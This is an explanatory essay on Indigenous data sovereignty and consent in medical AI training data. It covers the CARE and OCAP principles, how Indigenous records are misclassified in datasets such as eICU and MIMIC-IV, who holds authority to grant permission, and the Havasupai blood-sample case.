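# Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Consent in Training Data for Medical AI

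## What Indigenous data sovereignty means for a model trained on health data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, access, use and storage of data about their members, lands and knowledge. It covers all health data, including hospital records, survey answers, blood samples and the genomes sequenced from them. Developers of medical AI want this data because they train models on earlier patients' records to detect disease in scans or predict a patient's risk.

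About 476 million Indigenous people live in more than 90 countries, according to *Competing interests* (Cordes, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020) note in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that most of the data about Indigenous peoples is held by governments, hospitals and universities they do not run. A developer will therefore usually get Indigenous records from an institution and may never deal with the people the records describe.

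"Data sovereignty" more commonly means that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. Te Mana Raraunga's *Māori Data Sovereignty Network* page contrasts this with the Indigenous meaning, under which data remains subject to the laws of the nation it came from. Under the Indigenous meaning, a Māori donor's genome remains under Māori authority when a company stores it in Virginia. This is a claim about who ought to decide, and a court in Virginia may well not enforce it.

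### A right that belongs to a people

Privacy law mostly protects individuals by giving them rights over records that identify them. Those rights usually weaken or disappear once a hospital removes names and other identifiers. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 de-identified records from one small community and publishes the finding that 30% of the patients have an alcohol disorder. Nobody can identify a patient, so privacy law offers little remedy, but the finding reflects on everyone who lives there, including people whose records the researcher never had.

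The claim to a collective right addresses this gap. Cordes and colleagues cite guidelines for COVID-19 research that describe individual privacy protection as inadequate for Indigenous peoples and recommend collective protection through infrastructure that communities control. Norway had a similar gap. According to UiT's *Ethical Guidelines for Health Research in the Sami Population* page, extensive rules protected study participants, but none protected the group's rights to the data.

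How individual and collective rights fit together is less settled. Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) states that individual rights need to be balanced against those of the group and that the collective right prevails in some contexts, but it gives no test for identifying those contexts. Cordes and colleagues reviewed 24 articles on Indigenous health data and found a consensus that research always needs community-level consent, but no agreement on whether it also needs each person's consent. The question is hard when, for example, a woman wants her records included in a cancer study that her nation has refused.

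### The UN Declaration and the vocabulary of consent

Most statements of Indigenous data sovereignty rest on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted on 13 September 2007. It does not bind states as a treaty would. Its preamble, in the text that the United Nations (2008) published, recognises that Indigenous peoples hold collective rights "indispensable for their existence, well-being and integral development as peoples". Three articles matter most for data:

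- Article 18 gives Indigenous peoples the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives whom they choose by their own procedures.
- Article 19 obliges states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through those peoples' own institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.
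- Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and the manifestations of their sciences, technologies and cultures, "including human and genetic resources".

None of the three articles mentions data. Article 31 comes closest because it covers human genetic resources, which scientists now use in the form of genome sequences. Carroll and colleagues read the whole Declaration as honouring Indigenous control over Indigenous data, and single out Article 31 for reflecting debates about Indigenous cultural and intellectual property and research ethics. Article 19 is narrower than people often assume. It would cover a government's decision to open a national health database to AI developers, but its wording does not cover a company that trains a model on data it already has. The case for asking that company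 to seek consent has to rest on Articles 18 and 31, research ethics rules and the peoples' own laws.

Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that a people gives through its own institutions, without pressure, before the activity starts and knowing the relevant facts. Individual consent is one participant's agreement to the use of her own sample or record. Collective consent is approval by a community's recognised authority, which researchers seek in addition to each participant's consent. *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples* (Cohen, McWhirter and colleagues, 2026), a review of 186 papers, recommends that researchers approach the local governing organisation before individuals and the national ethics committee.

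Some Indigenous peoples have set up a body that gives collective consent. Norway's Sámi Parliament adopted guidelines for health research in 2019 and gave an expert ethics committee the power to grant collective consent. In Finland, the plenum of the Sámi Parliament elects a research ethics council, which decides on collective prior consent for research that concerns Sámi culture and traditional knowledge.

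Broad consent is a single agreement that covers future research not yet specified. Biobanks, which store samples and linked health data for research, favor it because they can't list every future study when they collect a sample. Cohen and colleagues object that reuse without new consent takes away people's ability to withdraw or to manage what happens to their samples. They cite a comparison in which Native Hawaiian respondents were significantly more likely than others to want informed consent for secondary use. Te Mana Raraunga takes a middle position, that data collected under less defined consent needs stronger governance.

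### OCAP, CARE and the local statements

The OCAP principles began in 1998, when the steering committee of a national survey of First Nations and Inuit health in Canada agreed on ownership, control and access. The committee soon added possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre explains in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* that the principles were created in large part because no Western law or concept recognised a community's rights in its information.

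Ownership means that a community collectively owns its information, as a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of research, from planning and review to managing the results. Access means that First Nations can obtain information about themselves wherever it is held, and can decide who else may. Possession is physical control of the data, which the Centre treats as the means by which a community can assert and protect its ownership. Possession is also the principle most likely to cause problems for a model builder. A hospital that consults the First Nation about every request but keeps the only copy of the data on its own server may satisfy control and access but not possession.

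OCAP applies only to First Nations, so a developer with Inuit or Métis records cannot rely on it. Each First Nation may interpret the principles in its own way. The Centre registered OCAP as a trademark after it found researchers and others distorting the original intent, and it warns that completing its training course does not mean the Centre endorses anyone's work.

CARE is the international counterpart. A workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted it in November 2018, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous data sovereignty groups, published it the following year. Its four principles are these:

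- Collective benefit: data systems must work in ways that let Indigenous peoples benefit from the data, for instance through better services or policy.
- Authority to control: Indigenous nations set the rules for governing their data, and take an active part in decisions about data that other institutions hold.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data must show how its use supports self-determination and collective benefit. Carroll and colleagues add that they should invest in the community's own data skills.
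- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, and Indigenous peoples themselves assess the harms, the benefits and the possible future uses.

CARE has no principle of possession, so a project can comply with it while the data sits on a university's server. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes CARE as a minimum standard, gives priority to local principles where they exist, and applies CARE to data already collected as well as to new data.

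The local statements share most of these principles but differ in ways that matter to a developer. Te Mana Raraunga wants Māori data stored in New Zealand whenever possible, and wants Māori to decide which data is restricted (*tapu*) and which is open (*noa*). In Australia, delegates to a 2018 summit endorsed Maiam nayri Wingara's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (2018), which asserts a right to data broken down to the level of the individual, the community and the First Nation. It also asserts that communities have the right not to take part in data processes that conflict with its principles. *Indigenous Governance of Data Held by Organisations* (Sedran-Price, Taitingfong and colleagues, 2026) is a later guide to applying the Australian principles inside institutions that hold Indigenous data. The Saami Council's *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)* principles adopt the four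 parts of CARE and add an explicit right of ownership. Much of SODA's wording concerns research data, so it applies less clearly to a model trained on routine clinical records.

### CARE and the FAIR principles

Researchers who share data usually follow a different set of principles, known as FAIR, which hold that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (2016) particularly emphasises machines' ability to find and use data automatically, which is also what someone assembling a training set wants. A genome file with a permanent identifier, a standard format and a clear licence does well on FAIR regardless of how the laboratory obtained the blood. The main criticism of FAIR on the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* page is that FAIR concentrates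 on features of the data that help people share it and leaves out power and history.

FAIR and CARE do not directly contradict each other. In *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021) stress that FAIR data need not be open. A nation can publish a description of a dataset, keep the records closed and state the terms of access in a form that software can read. The conflict comes from funders that go further than FAIR. According to Cohen and colleagues, the European Research Council, the US National Institutes of Health and Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council are among the funders that promote open or broad access to publicly funded data. A scientist with such a grant may be unable to meet the funder's terms and also keep a promise to an Indigenous community.

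For datasets that mix Indigenous and other records, Carroll, Herczog and colleagues propose attaching a machine-readable note to each Indigenous record, giving its origin and whom a user must ask for permission to use it. The idea is sensible, though someone must first work out which records are Indigenous. CARE is also harder to check than FAIR because it requires talking to people, whereas a researcher can assess FAIR alone. In 2021 no process existed for judging whether a project met CARE. The alliance now suggests that communities without their own data rules use CARE and a CARE Data Maturity Model to spell out what outsiders must do with their data.

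Cordes and colleagues acknowledge that strict data sovereignty rules can block data sharing, including national governments' collection of health data. They report a proposed compromise for cases where returning all the data to a community would disproportionately hamper research, a partnership in which Indigenous representatives keep the majority vote.

### How developers make a medical model

A medical model is trained on records that each pair an input with an answer. The input might be a photograph of a retina, a page of clinical notes or a list of gene variants, and the answer might be the diagnosis a doctor eventually made. During training, a computer runs the model on one record after another, compares the model's guess with the answer, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers the model learns, to make the next guess slightly better. The largest models have billions of parameters.

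Medical developers usually start with a model already trained on general text or images and continue its training on a smaller set of health records, a step called fine-tuning. Hospitals then run the finished model on new patients, a step called deployment. Those patients' records may help train the next version.

A model with a single parameter, *w*, shows what remains after training. It predicts the severity of a disease by multiplying a blood measurement by *w*, which starts at 1. Training changes *w* by 0.1 × measurement × error, where the error is the true severity minus the predicted severity. Patient A has a measurement of 2 and a true severity of 3. The model predicts 2, so the error is 1, and *w* rises by 0.2 to 1.2. Patient B has a measurement of 1 and a true severity of 1. The model now predicts 1.2, so the error is −0.2, and *w* falls by 0.02 to 1.18.

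The hospital then deletes Patient A's record, but *w* stays at 1.18. If Patient A had never taken part, *w* would have ended at exactly 1, because the model's first guess for Patient B would have been right. Subtracting the 0.2 that Patient A added would give 0.98, which is also wrong, because the correction for Patient B depended on how Patient A had already changed *w*. In a real model, millions of records interact like this across all the parameters, which is why machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen records after training, is a research field rather than a routine operation.

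### Why consent is hard to attach to a model

Communities have difficulty controlling their data because a record has a lasting influence on a model's parameters, and also because developers copy data. A set of hospital records may pass to a research server and then to a cloud provider, with a cleaned version and a backup at each stop, and the community holds none of these copies. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* claims that meaningful control is lost once data leaves a country to help train a global model. This is a fair description of a dataset that anyone can download, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a contract can bind the recipient and some arrangements let a model train without the data leaving where it is held.

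A model can also be reused for many later purposes. A community might agree to the use of its members' retinal photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease. The developer can later fine-tune the same model to estimate kidney function, or sell it to an insurer, without using the photographs again. A consent form that covers only uses of the data may not cover these uses of the model, and most of the statements described above are about data. The exception is Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), which extends the principle of Māori authority and control to algorithms.

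An Australian perinatal mental health project is an example of wider governance. Aboriginal women, Elders, researchers and midwives helped design the programme, and the developers used only de-identified data from women who had consented to research. In *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, the developers hold that the model's development, interpretation and any future deployment should stay under Aboriginal-led governance. They also reject using synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, to get around consent. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, Khan, Bear and colleagues (2026) report that 15 of the 18 publications they reviewed stressed Indigenous involvement at the design stage, well before deployment.

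A developer who excludes all Indigenous health data can worsen care for Indigenous people, because doctors and models then know little about the gene variants and patterns of illness in their communities. But taking the data without authority repeats an old wrong. First Nations in Canada cite the 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona as one example. Cohen and colleagues attribute the shortage of Indigenous genomic data largely to mistrust created by colonial research practices, so a developer who takes data without authority today is likely to leave later models with less of it.

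## Finding Indigenous data in a dataset and the authority that governs it

A developer's first task is to list every source of training data, the Indigenous peoples whose members are probably in it, and the body that can decide on its use. Without this inventory, the developer doesn't know whom to ask for permission. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that New Zealand's universities lack internal mechanisms for tracking the Māori research data they hold. The universities don't know how much they have, so Māori cannot govern data they don't know about.

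### How Indigenous data enters a training set

The most obvious way Indigenous data enters a dataset is through hospital records. A hospital in Tucson or Alice Springs treats Indigenous patients every day, so any large extract of its records will include them, even if nobody planned it. Some hospitals contribute de-identified records to public research collections. Developers of medical AI often use two such collections from American intensive-care units: eICU, which covers more than 139,000 patients from many hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, which covers one hospital in Boston.

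Indigenous data can also enter a dataset through biobanks. Beans, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*, warn that some large genetic studies in the United States recruit American Indian and Alaska Native people away from tribal lands, bypassing the tribes' own review. They raise this concern in discussing All of Us, a National Institutes of Health programme that aims to represent the country's diversity.

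Developers also buy data, such as insurance claims or scans that a broker has collected from many hospitals. The broker may have deleted the race field or the hospital's name before the sale, so the buyer should ask for both in the contract. Text scraped from the web has no race field, but it can include studies of a named tribe or descriptions of its traditional medicine. Brown and colleagues define Māori research data to include data about communities, knowledge systems and environments, so a study can fall under Māori authority without containing any patient records. A developer who starts from another company's pre-trained model usually cannot list the text the model was trained on, and should note this in the inventory.

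### How the records become hard to find

Sometimes nobody records a patient's Indigenous status. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* describes clerks who judged race by looking at the patient, or asked about it without a standard method, and who overused the category "other". Australia has a standard question, but some staff are reluctant to ask it and some patients choose not to answer. Data holders treat the blanks differently. *Variation in public hospital costs for children and young patients*, a study of Sydney children's hospitals, put them in an "unknown" group, while an Australian study of kidney failure counted patients with no reported ethnicity as non-Indigenous. A developer who receives only the final Indigenous status column can't tell how the blanks were handled.

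Even a good registry can miss many Indigenous people. Baldwin, De La Mata and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the gap in kidney disease*, linked the national kidney failure registry to nine other health datasets for 11,708 patients in New South Wales. They identified 693 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in the linked data. The registry had the correct status for 464 of them (67%), and for only 53.8% of those in major cities.

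Aboriginal patients whose status the registry missed also had better outcomes than those it recorded correctly. Of the patients recorded correctly, 12.2% received a transplant and 56.0% died, compared with 23.1% and 44.5% of those missed. A model trained on the registry's label would therefore underestimate Aboriginal patients' transplant rate and overestimate their death rate.

Missing records can also cause the opposite error. In *Moving beyond the empty cell*, El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) note that Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other patients to discharge themselves from intensive care against medical advice. Patients who leave this way have nearly 50% higher mortality over eight years, but their later illness never reaches the record. El Mir and colleagues conclude that models trained without this data underestimate how ill these patients are. The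 usual remedy, filling gaps with statistical estimates, assumes that similar patients appear elsewhere in the data, and here they often don't.

In other datasets, the hospital recorded Indigenous status and a later user merged it into "Other". *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) placed 502 American Indian or Alaska Native patients from the STARR database in an "Other race/ethnicity" group of more than 24,000. An "Other" group may also contain no Indigenous patients. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) checked the hospital records for one such group in a set of heart scans and found mostly Asian patients and patients with no stated race.

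Privacy protection also removes information needed to find Indigenous data. British hospitals in one COVID-19 dataset merged small ethnic groups into "Other" so that nobody could identify individuals. The Canadian Precision Health Initiative, launched in 2025 to assemble more than 100,000 genomes, removes Indigenous identifiers. These steps protect individuals but leave Indigenous nations unable to find their members' data.

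### What the intensive-care tables contain

The counts below come from the cohort tables for eICU and MIMIC-IV in *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* (Chen, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on deleting patients from trained models. The "Other" and "Unknown" rows for MIMIC-IV are added together.

| Cohort | Total | Native American | Other or unknown |
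|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, predicting shock | 48,288 stays | 262 (0.5%) | 2,682 (5.6%) |
| eICU, predicting death in hospital | 30,529 records | A dash | 1,869 (6.1%) |
| MIMIC-IV, predicting death in hospital | 54,831 records | No row | 8,397 (15.3%) |

The eICU cohort may include Native American patients despite the dash. The other five groups add up to the cohort's total of 30,529, so any Native American patients must be in the "Other/Unknown" group. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* used the same task and had identical counts of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, but had 1,659 patients in its "other or unknown" row, 210 fewer. Those 210 may be the Native American patients, though the published tables can't confirm it. The original eICU patient table can, because Native American is one of its options, according to *Racial Disparities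 in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022).

MIMIC-IV also has more detail than the cohort tables. Feeney and colleagues matched 4,579 patients with heart scans to their MIMIC-IV clinical records and found that four of them (0.09%) were American Indian. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) left Native American patients out of its analysis by race because there were so few. These counts are too small to test a model's accuracy reliably, but they still belong in the inventory.

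By contrast, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, found 38,736 Indigenous patients among 1,035,890 in the Australian and New Zealand intensive-care database, using its Australian admissions from 2018 to 2024. They worked with Australia's Indigenous Data Network. The difference is partly due to Boston's small Native American population, but hospitals in Australia also ask for and record Indigenous status.

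### An inventory procedure

The following steps would have caught most of these problems.

1. List every source, including any pre-trained model, with its holder, dates, hospitals or regions, and terms of use.
2. Go back to the original race, ethnicity and nation fields. A cleaned benchmark may already have merged or dropped the categories that matter.
3. Break up "Other", "Unknown" and blank entries, and ask the holder how staff collected the answers.
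4. Estimate how many Indigenous people the field misses, using a published validation study or a comparison with the local population.
5. Check for people whom the field wrongly labels as Indigenous.
6. Record the nation or region for each group, the body to approach, and the evidence for both. Mark the group "unresolved" if any of this is missing.

The estimate in step 4 needs two measures of the field's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of Indigenous people whom the field labels correctly, and positive predictive value is the share of labelled people who are Indigenous. The true number of Indigenous people is roughly the labelled number × positive predictive value ÷ sensitivity. In Baldwin and colleagues' registry, positive predictive value was 95.9% and sensitivity was 67.0%. If a developer has a similar registry with 200 labelled patients, about 192 of them are Indigenous, and the true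 total is 200 × 0.959 ÷ 0.670, or about 286. The other 94 or so Indigenous patients are unlabelled, and their data would remain in the training data if the developer removed only the labelled records.

Baldwin and colleagues found the unlabelled people with a New South Wales health ministry rule. If a person appears in three or more independent datasets, at least two must record them as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. If they appear in only one or two, one such record is enough. Linking the registry to hospital admissions data alone raised its sensitivity to 94.8%, so a developer may need to link only one good dataset.

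Record linkage is also the usual way to correct Indigenous misclassification elsewhere. *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* cites a review of 97 studies of the problem, 87% of which used it. *Assessment of Racial Misclassification Among American Indian and Alaska Native Identity* found that 82% of articles on American cancer data linked their data to Indian Health Service or tribal clinic records, and only 2% to tribal rolls, the lists of a tribe's citizens. Clinic records are easier to get, but they miss people who never use those clinics, including many who live in cities.

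Step 5 matters because a dataset can also wrongly label many people as Native. Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, studied a Minnesota county and found 1,271 people with at least one record of American Indian or Alaska Native race. They judged 225 of them misclassified, 200 because they had needed interpreters for languages from outside North America (mostly from the Indian subcontinent and Southeast Asia) and 25 because they had reported immigrating from another continent. Depending on the year, 39% to 47% of the correctly classified people smoked, compared with 8% to 23% of the misclassified people. Including the misclassified people would have made the Native smoking rate look lower than it was.

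Linkage can label people as Indigenous even if they declined to tell a hospital that they are, a problem that error rates don't measure. An Aboriginal ethics committee approved the study by Baldwin and colleagues, and an Aboriginal steering committee had made it a priority. A developer without such approval should only estimate the total number of Indigenous people and not label individuals. Guessing from surnames or DNA ancestry is worse than linkage, because neither shows whether a nation regards someone as a member.

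### Who can give permission

In the United States, tribes are sovereign nations, and many regulate research through a research code or a tribal institutional review board, a committee that approves studies involving people. Arizona's public universities have had a policy on consulting tribes since 2018. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* describes tribal authority as covering every component of research, including de-identified and aggregate data. A developer who works with these tribes may therefore still need to ask their permission after removing patients' names.

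Brown and colleagues recommend recognising Māori authority at whatever scale fits the data, which may be an *iwi* (tribe), a *hapū* (a subdivision of an iwi) or another Māori collective. They add that a university can support Māori sovereignty over data but can never claim it. A university's Māori advisory committee may therefore be a good place to ask which iwi to approach, but it can't consent on an iwi's behalf.

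A state or national Indigenous body is sometimes the practical starting point. The Aboriginal Health and Medical Research Council in New South Wales approved the study of Sydney children's hospitals, including a waiver of individual consent for de-identified records. Regional health bodies have a similar role in Alaska. *Alaska Native genomic research* names Southcentral Foundation, a regional tribal health organisation that serves more than 65,000 people, and the Alaska Native Health Board, a statewide advocacy organisation for more than 230 tribes. An advocacy organisation can explain the process and introduce a developer to the tribes, but its letter of support does not give consent on behalf of their governments.

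Urban Indigenous organisations often hold Indigenous data. The Tucson Indian Center has served the Native community in Tucson, Arizona, since 1963, with services that include primary care and diabetes prevention. In *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms*, Baysa, Lopez and Fred recall that for years outsiders' questions shaped nearly all the data it collected, and describe its move to a governance model founded on Indigenous values. Such a centre can refuse to share its own records and set conditions on their use, but it usually serves people from many nations and is not the government of any of them.

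About 71% of tribal citizens live off tribal lands, partly because federal policy pushed their families into cities, and the rules on who reviews research there are unclear. Beans and colleagues held a workshop in March and April 2021 to discuss genetic research on American Indian and Alaska Native people outside tribal jurisdiction. Thirty-six people with experience in law, genetics, bioethics and tribal health met online for three sessions.

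The experts invited to the workshop proposed several remedies. Tribes could sign agreements, grounded in treaty rights, that would justify oversight by urban organisations. A data trust could govern shared data, with a board to oversee its use and protect participants. The experts also wanted "urban confer", a formal process for consulting urban Indian organisations, to supplement consultation with tribes. Only the Indian Health Service has such a policy now. Several of the experts work for tribal organisations, but the workshop did not commit any tribe to these proposals. They are still the most direct guidance available for records from a city hospital.

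### Why European privacy law does not fill the gap

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to identifiable individuals. A Sámi patient can ask a hospital what data it holds about her, but the Sámi as a people have no equivalent right. *Open science in Sámi research* notes that the regulation classes ethnic origin as sensitive data, and this classification protects each person's record. The GDPR no longer applies once data is truly anonymous.

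Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson (2026), in *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations*, examine how the Nordic countries govern health research involving the Sámi. Norway requires individual and collective consent when the research includes the Sámi as a group or covers places where they are a significant share of the population. The second condition is useful to a developer because it can be checked even if the records have no ethnicity field. The rule has an exception for the use of health or social care services, so anyone with routine clinical records should ask the Sámi ethics committee whether the exception applies.

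Sweden has no national Sámi guidelines for health research. Its research council endorsed the CARE principles in 2024 but gave no concrete guidance, so researchers often borrow the Norwegian rules or those of Sámiid Riikkasearvi, an association of Sámi in Sweden. Finland adopted detailed guidelines in 2024, but Siri and colleagues report that no review board oversees their implementation. The Finnish Sámi Parliament's ethics council decides on research into culture and traditional knowledge, and a model trained on hospital scans may fall outside that remit. Outside northern Norway, individual researchers largely decide whether to seek collective consent.

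Siri and colleagues suggest that a joint controller agreement under the GDPR could give a Sámi community a legal share in decisions about personal data. A "controller" is an organisation that decides why and how to process such data, and universities usually hold that position. The idea is promising, but a joint controller also takes on legal duties and possible liability, which a small community may not want.

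SAMINOR, a health survey of areas with Sámi and non-Sámi residents, relies largely on contracts to govern access to its data. The university remains the data controller, and anyone can read the description of the data. Before releasing records, the project board checks that applicants understand Sámi culture and society, have collective consent and ethics approval, and will serve the survey's aims. The applicant's institution then signs a time-limited contract.

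### Cases with no obvious authority

A patient may have a Navajo mother and a Hopi father, but eICU allows only one race entry and doesn't record nations. If the developer can reach her, she can say which nations to ask. If not, the nation where she is enrolled as a citizen is a reasonable authority for her routine records. Her genome also contains information about relatives in both nations, so asking both is safer for genomic data, although this gives each a veto.

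Some Indigenous people are not enrolled in a tribe because they do not meet its rules for citizenship or have never applied. A tribal council has a weaker claim to decide for them, but a harmful finding about the community will affect them as much as anyone else. Their own consent matters most, with advice from an urban or regional organisation that serves them.

The workshop participants wanted group protections for all Indigenous peoples in the United States, whether or not the federal government recognises them. An unrecognised group may have no power to enforce a refusal, but a developer can still commit by contract to honour one. Deciding who represents the group is harder. A good test, from the UN Declaration, is whether the members chose their representatives by their own procedures.

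The participants proposed urban confer as a supplement to consulting tribes, so an urban organisation's approval should not override a tribal government's refusal. Two related nations may also disagree about genetic research. Each can decide for its own members, but the participants noted that researchers can draw genetic inferences across groups with shared histories. If one nation agrees and the other refuses, the developer should exclude the refusing nation's records and agree not to publish findings about that nation.

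The table gives a starting point for each situation. Its last column is a cautious default, and a nation's own law takes precedence over it.

| What the developer knows | Whom to ask | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| The nation, and it has a review board | The board, and the council if the nation's code requires it | Keep the records out of training |
| The nation, but it has no board | The council or a body it names | Keep the records out of training |
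| A region with many nations | The regional health body for the process, then the nations it identifies | Keep unresolved nations' records out |
| A city clinic with patients from many nations | The urban organisation and the nations represented | Use only records whose nations have agreed |
| Norwegian records from an area with many Sámi residents | The Sámi ethics committee for health research | Do not start |
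| An unrecognised group | Representatives chosen by its members | Keep the records out of training |
| Only the label "Native American" | The data holder, for the nation or region | Mark as unresolved and keep out |
| Text about a named people | That people's governing body | Remove it if possible and document it if not |

### The objection that no one can speak for a scattered population

The United States had 574 federally recognised tribes in 2023, and most of their citizens live off tribal lands. Critics of collective authority can fairly ask why a tribal council hundreds of miles away should control the hospital record of someone in Chicago who may never have voted for it and would happily take part in research. They argue that only individual consent makes sense in a city, and that requiring collective consent gives strangers control of a person's data.

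The workshop participants replied mainly by appealing to solidarity, the idea that a nation has a duty to care for its members wherever they live. They argued that a few people's genetic data can reveal information about the whole group, so one person's choice imposes risks on others who were never asked. This argument is strong for genomes and for any study that names a community, but weaker for a chest scan in a dataset that records no nation, because the finding is unlikely to reflect on any particular people.

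Another reply is that other institutions already make collective decisions for scattered members. One participant observed that Americans are comfortable with corporate rights, a form of collective right, but not with tribal rights. Tribal citizens also remain citizens of their nation when they move away. The comparison with corporations shows that collective authority is possible, but not that every council's decision should bind a member who disagrees.

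A more modest proposal from the workshop avoids much of the conflict. A tribal council would review a study and publish its position, and members in the city would then decide for themselves whether to join. This doesn't require the council to enforce a ban in Chicago, which it cannot do. However, tribes that regard data as a collective resource may reject the arrangement because the council could only advise, not veto.

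None of these replies solves the problem of the 262 Native American stays in eICU. The patients left intensive care more than a decade ago and their records are de-identified, so a council can't advise them. The race field doesn't give a nation, so a developer can't tell which council to ask. The developer can ask the people who maintain the dataset whether the hospitals kept more detail, and approach nations near those hospitals if they did. Until then, the inventory entry should read "262 stays, nation unknown, no authority identified".

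## Deciding whether samples and records already collected may be used

Most developers of medical AI train on data that somebody else collected, often years earlier and for another purpose. Once a developer knows which peoples are in an old collection and whom to approach, it has five options: use the collection under the original consent, ask an ethics committee to waive consent, ask the participants and their nation for consent again, return the collection, or leave it out of the training data.

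Relying on the original consent is the simplest option, and it is reasonable when the model does what the participants agreed to. If a nation's members gave retinal photographs for research on detecting diabetic eye disease, they have agreed to a model that detects it. Relying on that consent is harder to justify when the developer wants to use the photographs for anything else.

A waiver lets researchers go ahead without asking the participants. In the United States the main rules are the Common Rule, which covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, quotes the four conditions for a waiver in the 2005 version:

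- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants.
- The waiver will not harm their rights and welfare.
- Researchers could not practicably do the work without it.
- Researchers will give participants further information afterwards, where appropriate.

The government revised the rule in 2017, so a developer should check the current wording. The third condition can be harder to meet for Indigenous data. Researchers may be unable to find 50,000 former patients of a city hospital, but a nation of a few hundred people with one clinic usually knows where its members are.

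Many developers will not need a waiver under federal law. The office that interprets the Common Rule does not count work on coded samples as research on human subjects if the samples come from a different project and the new researchers can't readily identify the donors. A tribe's own law may still apply. NIH's *Arizona State University Case*, a set of teaching slides, quotes the government's 2017 statement that the Common Rule does not alter tribal laws that give participants additional protection.

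Asking for consent again takes time and may end in refusal, but people may also agree with conditions. The Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* reports a survey of 690 Navajo people, 63% of whom did not know about the moratorium. Those who did know were more willing to donate samples under conditions such as approval by community leaders and a focus on diseases that affect the community. This is only an association, but it is some evidence that people who care about control will not necessarily refuse.

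Returning a collection makes sense for blood samples, or for data whose holder can account for every copy. A developer who received one of many copies can only delete it and tell the holder why.

### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai live in Supai Village, at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an Arizona State University (ASU) anthropologist who had worked there since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. By one estimate, 45% of the men and 50% of the women had the disease. Martin brought in Therese Markow, an ASU geneticist. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' opinion in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the tribe probably would not be interested, though he didn't rule it out. Almost immediately, she began applying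 for a grant to study schizophrenia among the Havasupai.

Martin told the tribal council that the project would teach people about diabetes, screen them for it, and look for genes linked to it. Starting in 1990, the team took blood from more than 200 people. In exchange, the university let 15 members of the tribe attend some summer courses free. In November 1991, Markow reported that tribe members' genes varied too little for genetics to explain the disease. Martin thought the project had ended there.

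Research on the samples continued for more than a decade. Drabiak-Syed counts 23 papers, articles and dissertations that used the blood, 15 of them on schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The migration work supported the theory that the ancestors of Native Americans came from Asia, whereas the Havasupai believe they originated in the Grand Canyon. In a 1991 grant application, Markow put the rate of schizophrenia at 7% among the Havasupai, against 1% in other populations, and traced every case to one medicine man of the 1880s. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services in the village said he had no idea where the 7% came from, because he knew of no study that had diagnosed the disease there.

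Martin learned in 2002 that the other research had taken place. In March 2003 he invited Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at the university, to a doctoral student's dissertation defence. She asked the student whether he had permission to use the blood. By Drabiak-Syed's account, he admitted he had not asked and had assumed Markow had everything in order. In May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from the reservation. The university and the tribe agreed on an outside investigation by Stephen Hart, a Phoenix lawyer, who delivered a 152-page report that December.

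Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004. The tribe filed its own suit in March, a week after offering to settle for $50 million.

### What the form covered and what people understood

The university's best defence was the written consent form, which more than 100 people signed in the first year. The form's stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", and Markow argued that this wording let her study any disease or behavioural problem among the Havasupai.

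On the form's wording alone, Markow was right about schizophrenia. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* accepts that the wording would permit all the later studies, but it treats a signed form as evidence of what the parties agreed, not as the agreement itself. Even on a generous reading, the migration studies are hard to fit under the form, because migration is not a disorder. Markow also broke other terms of the form. It promised that the research would take place at ASU and that all information would stay private, yet she sent samples to other universities and a commercial laboratory, and some of them still carried identifiers.

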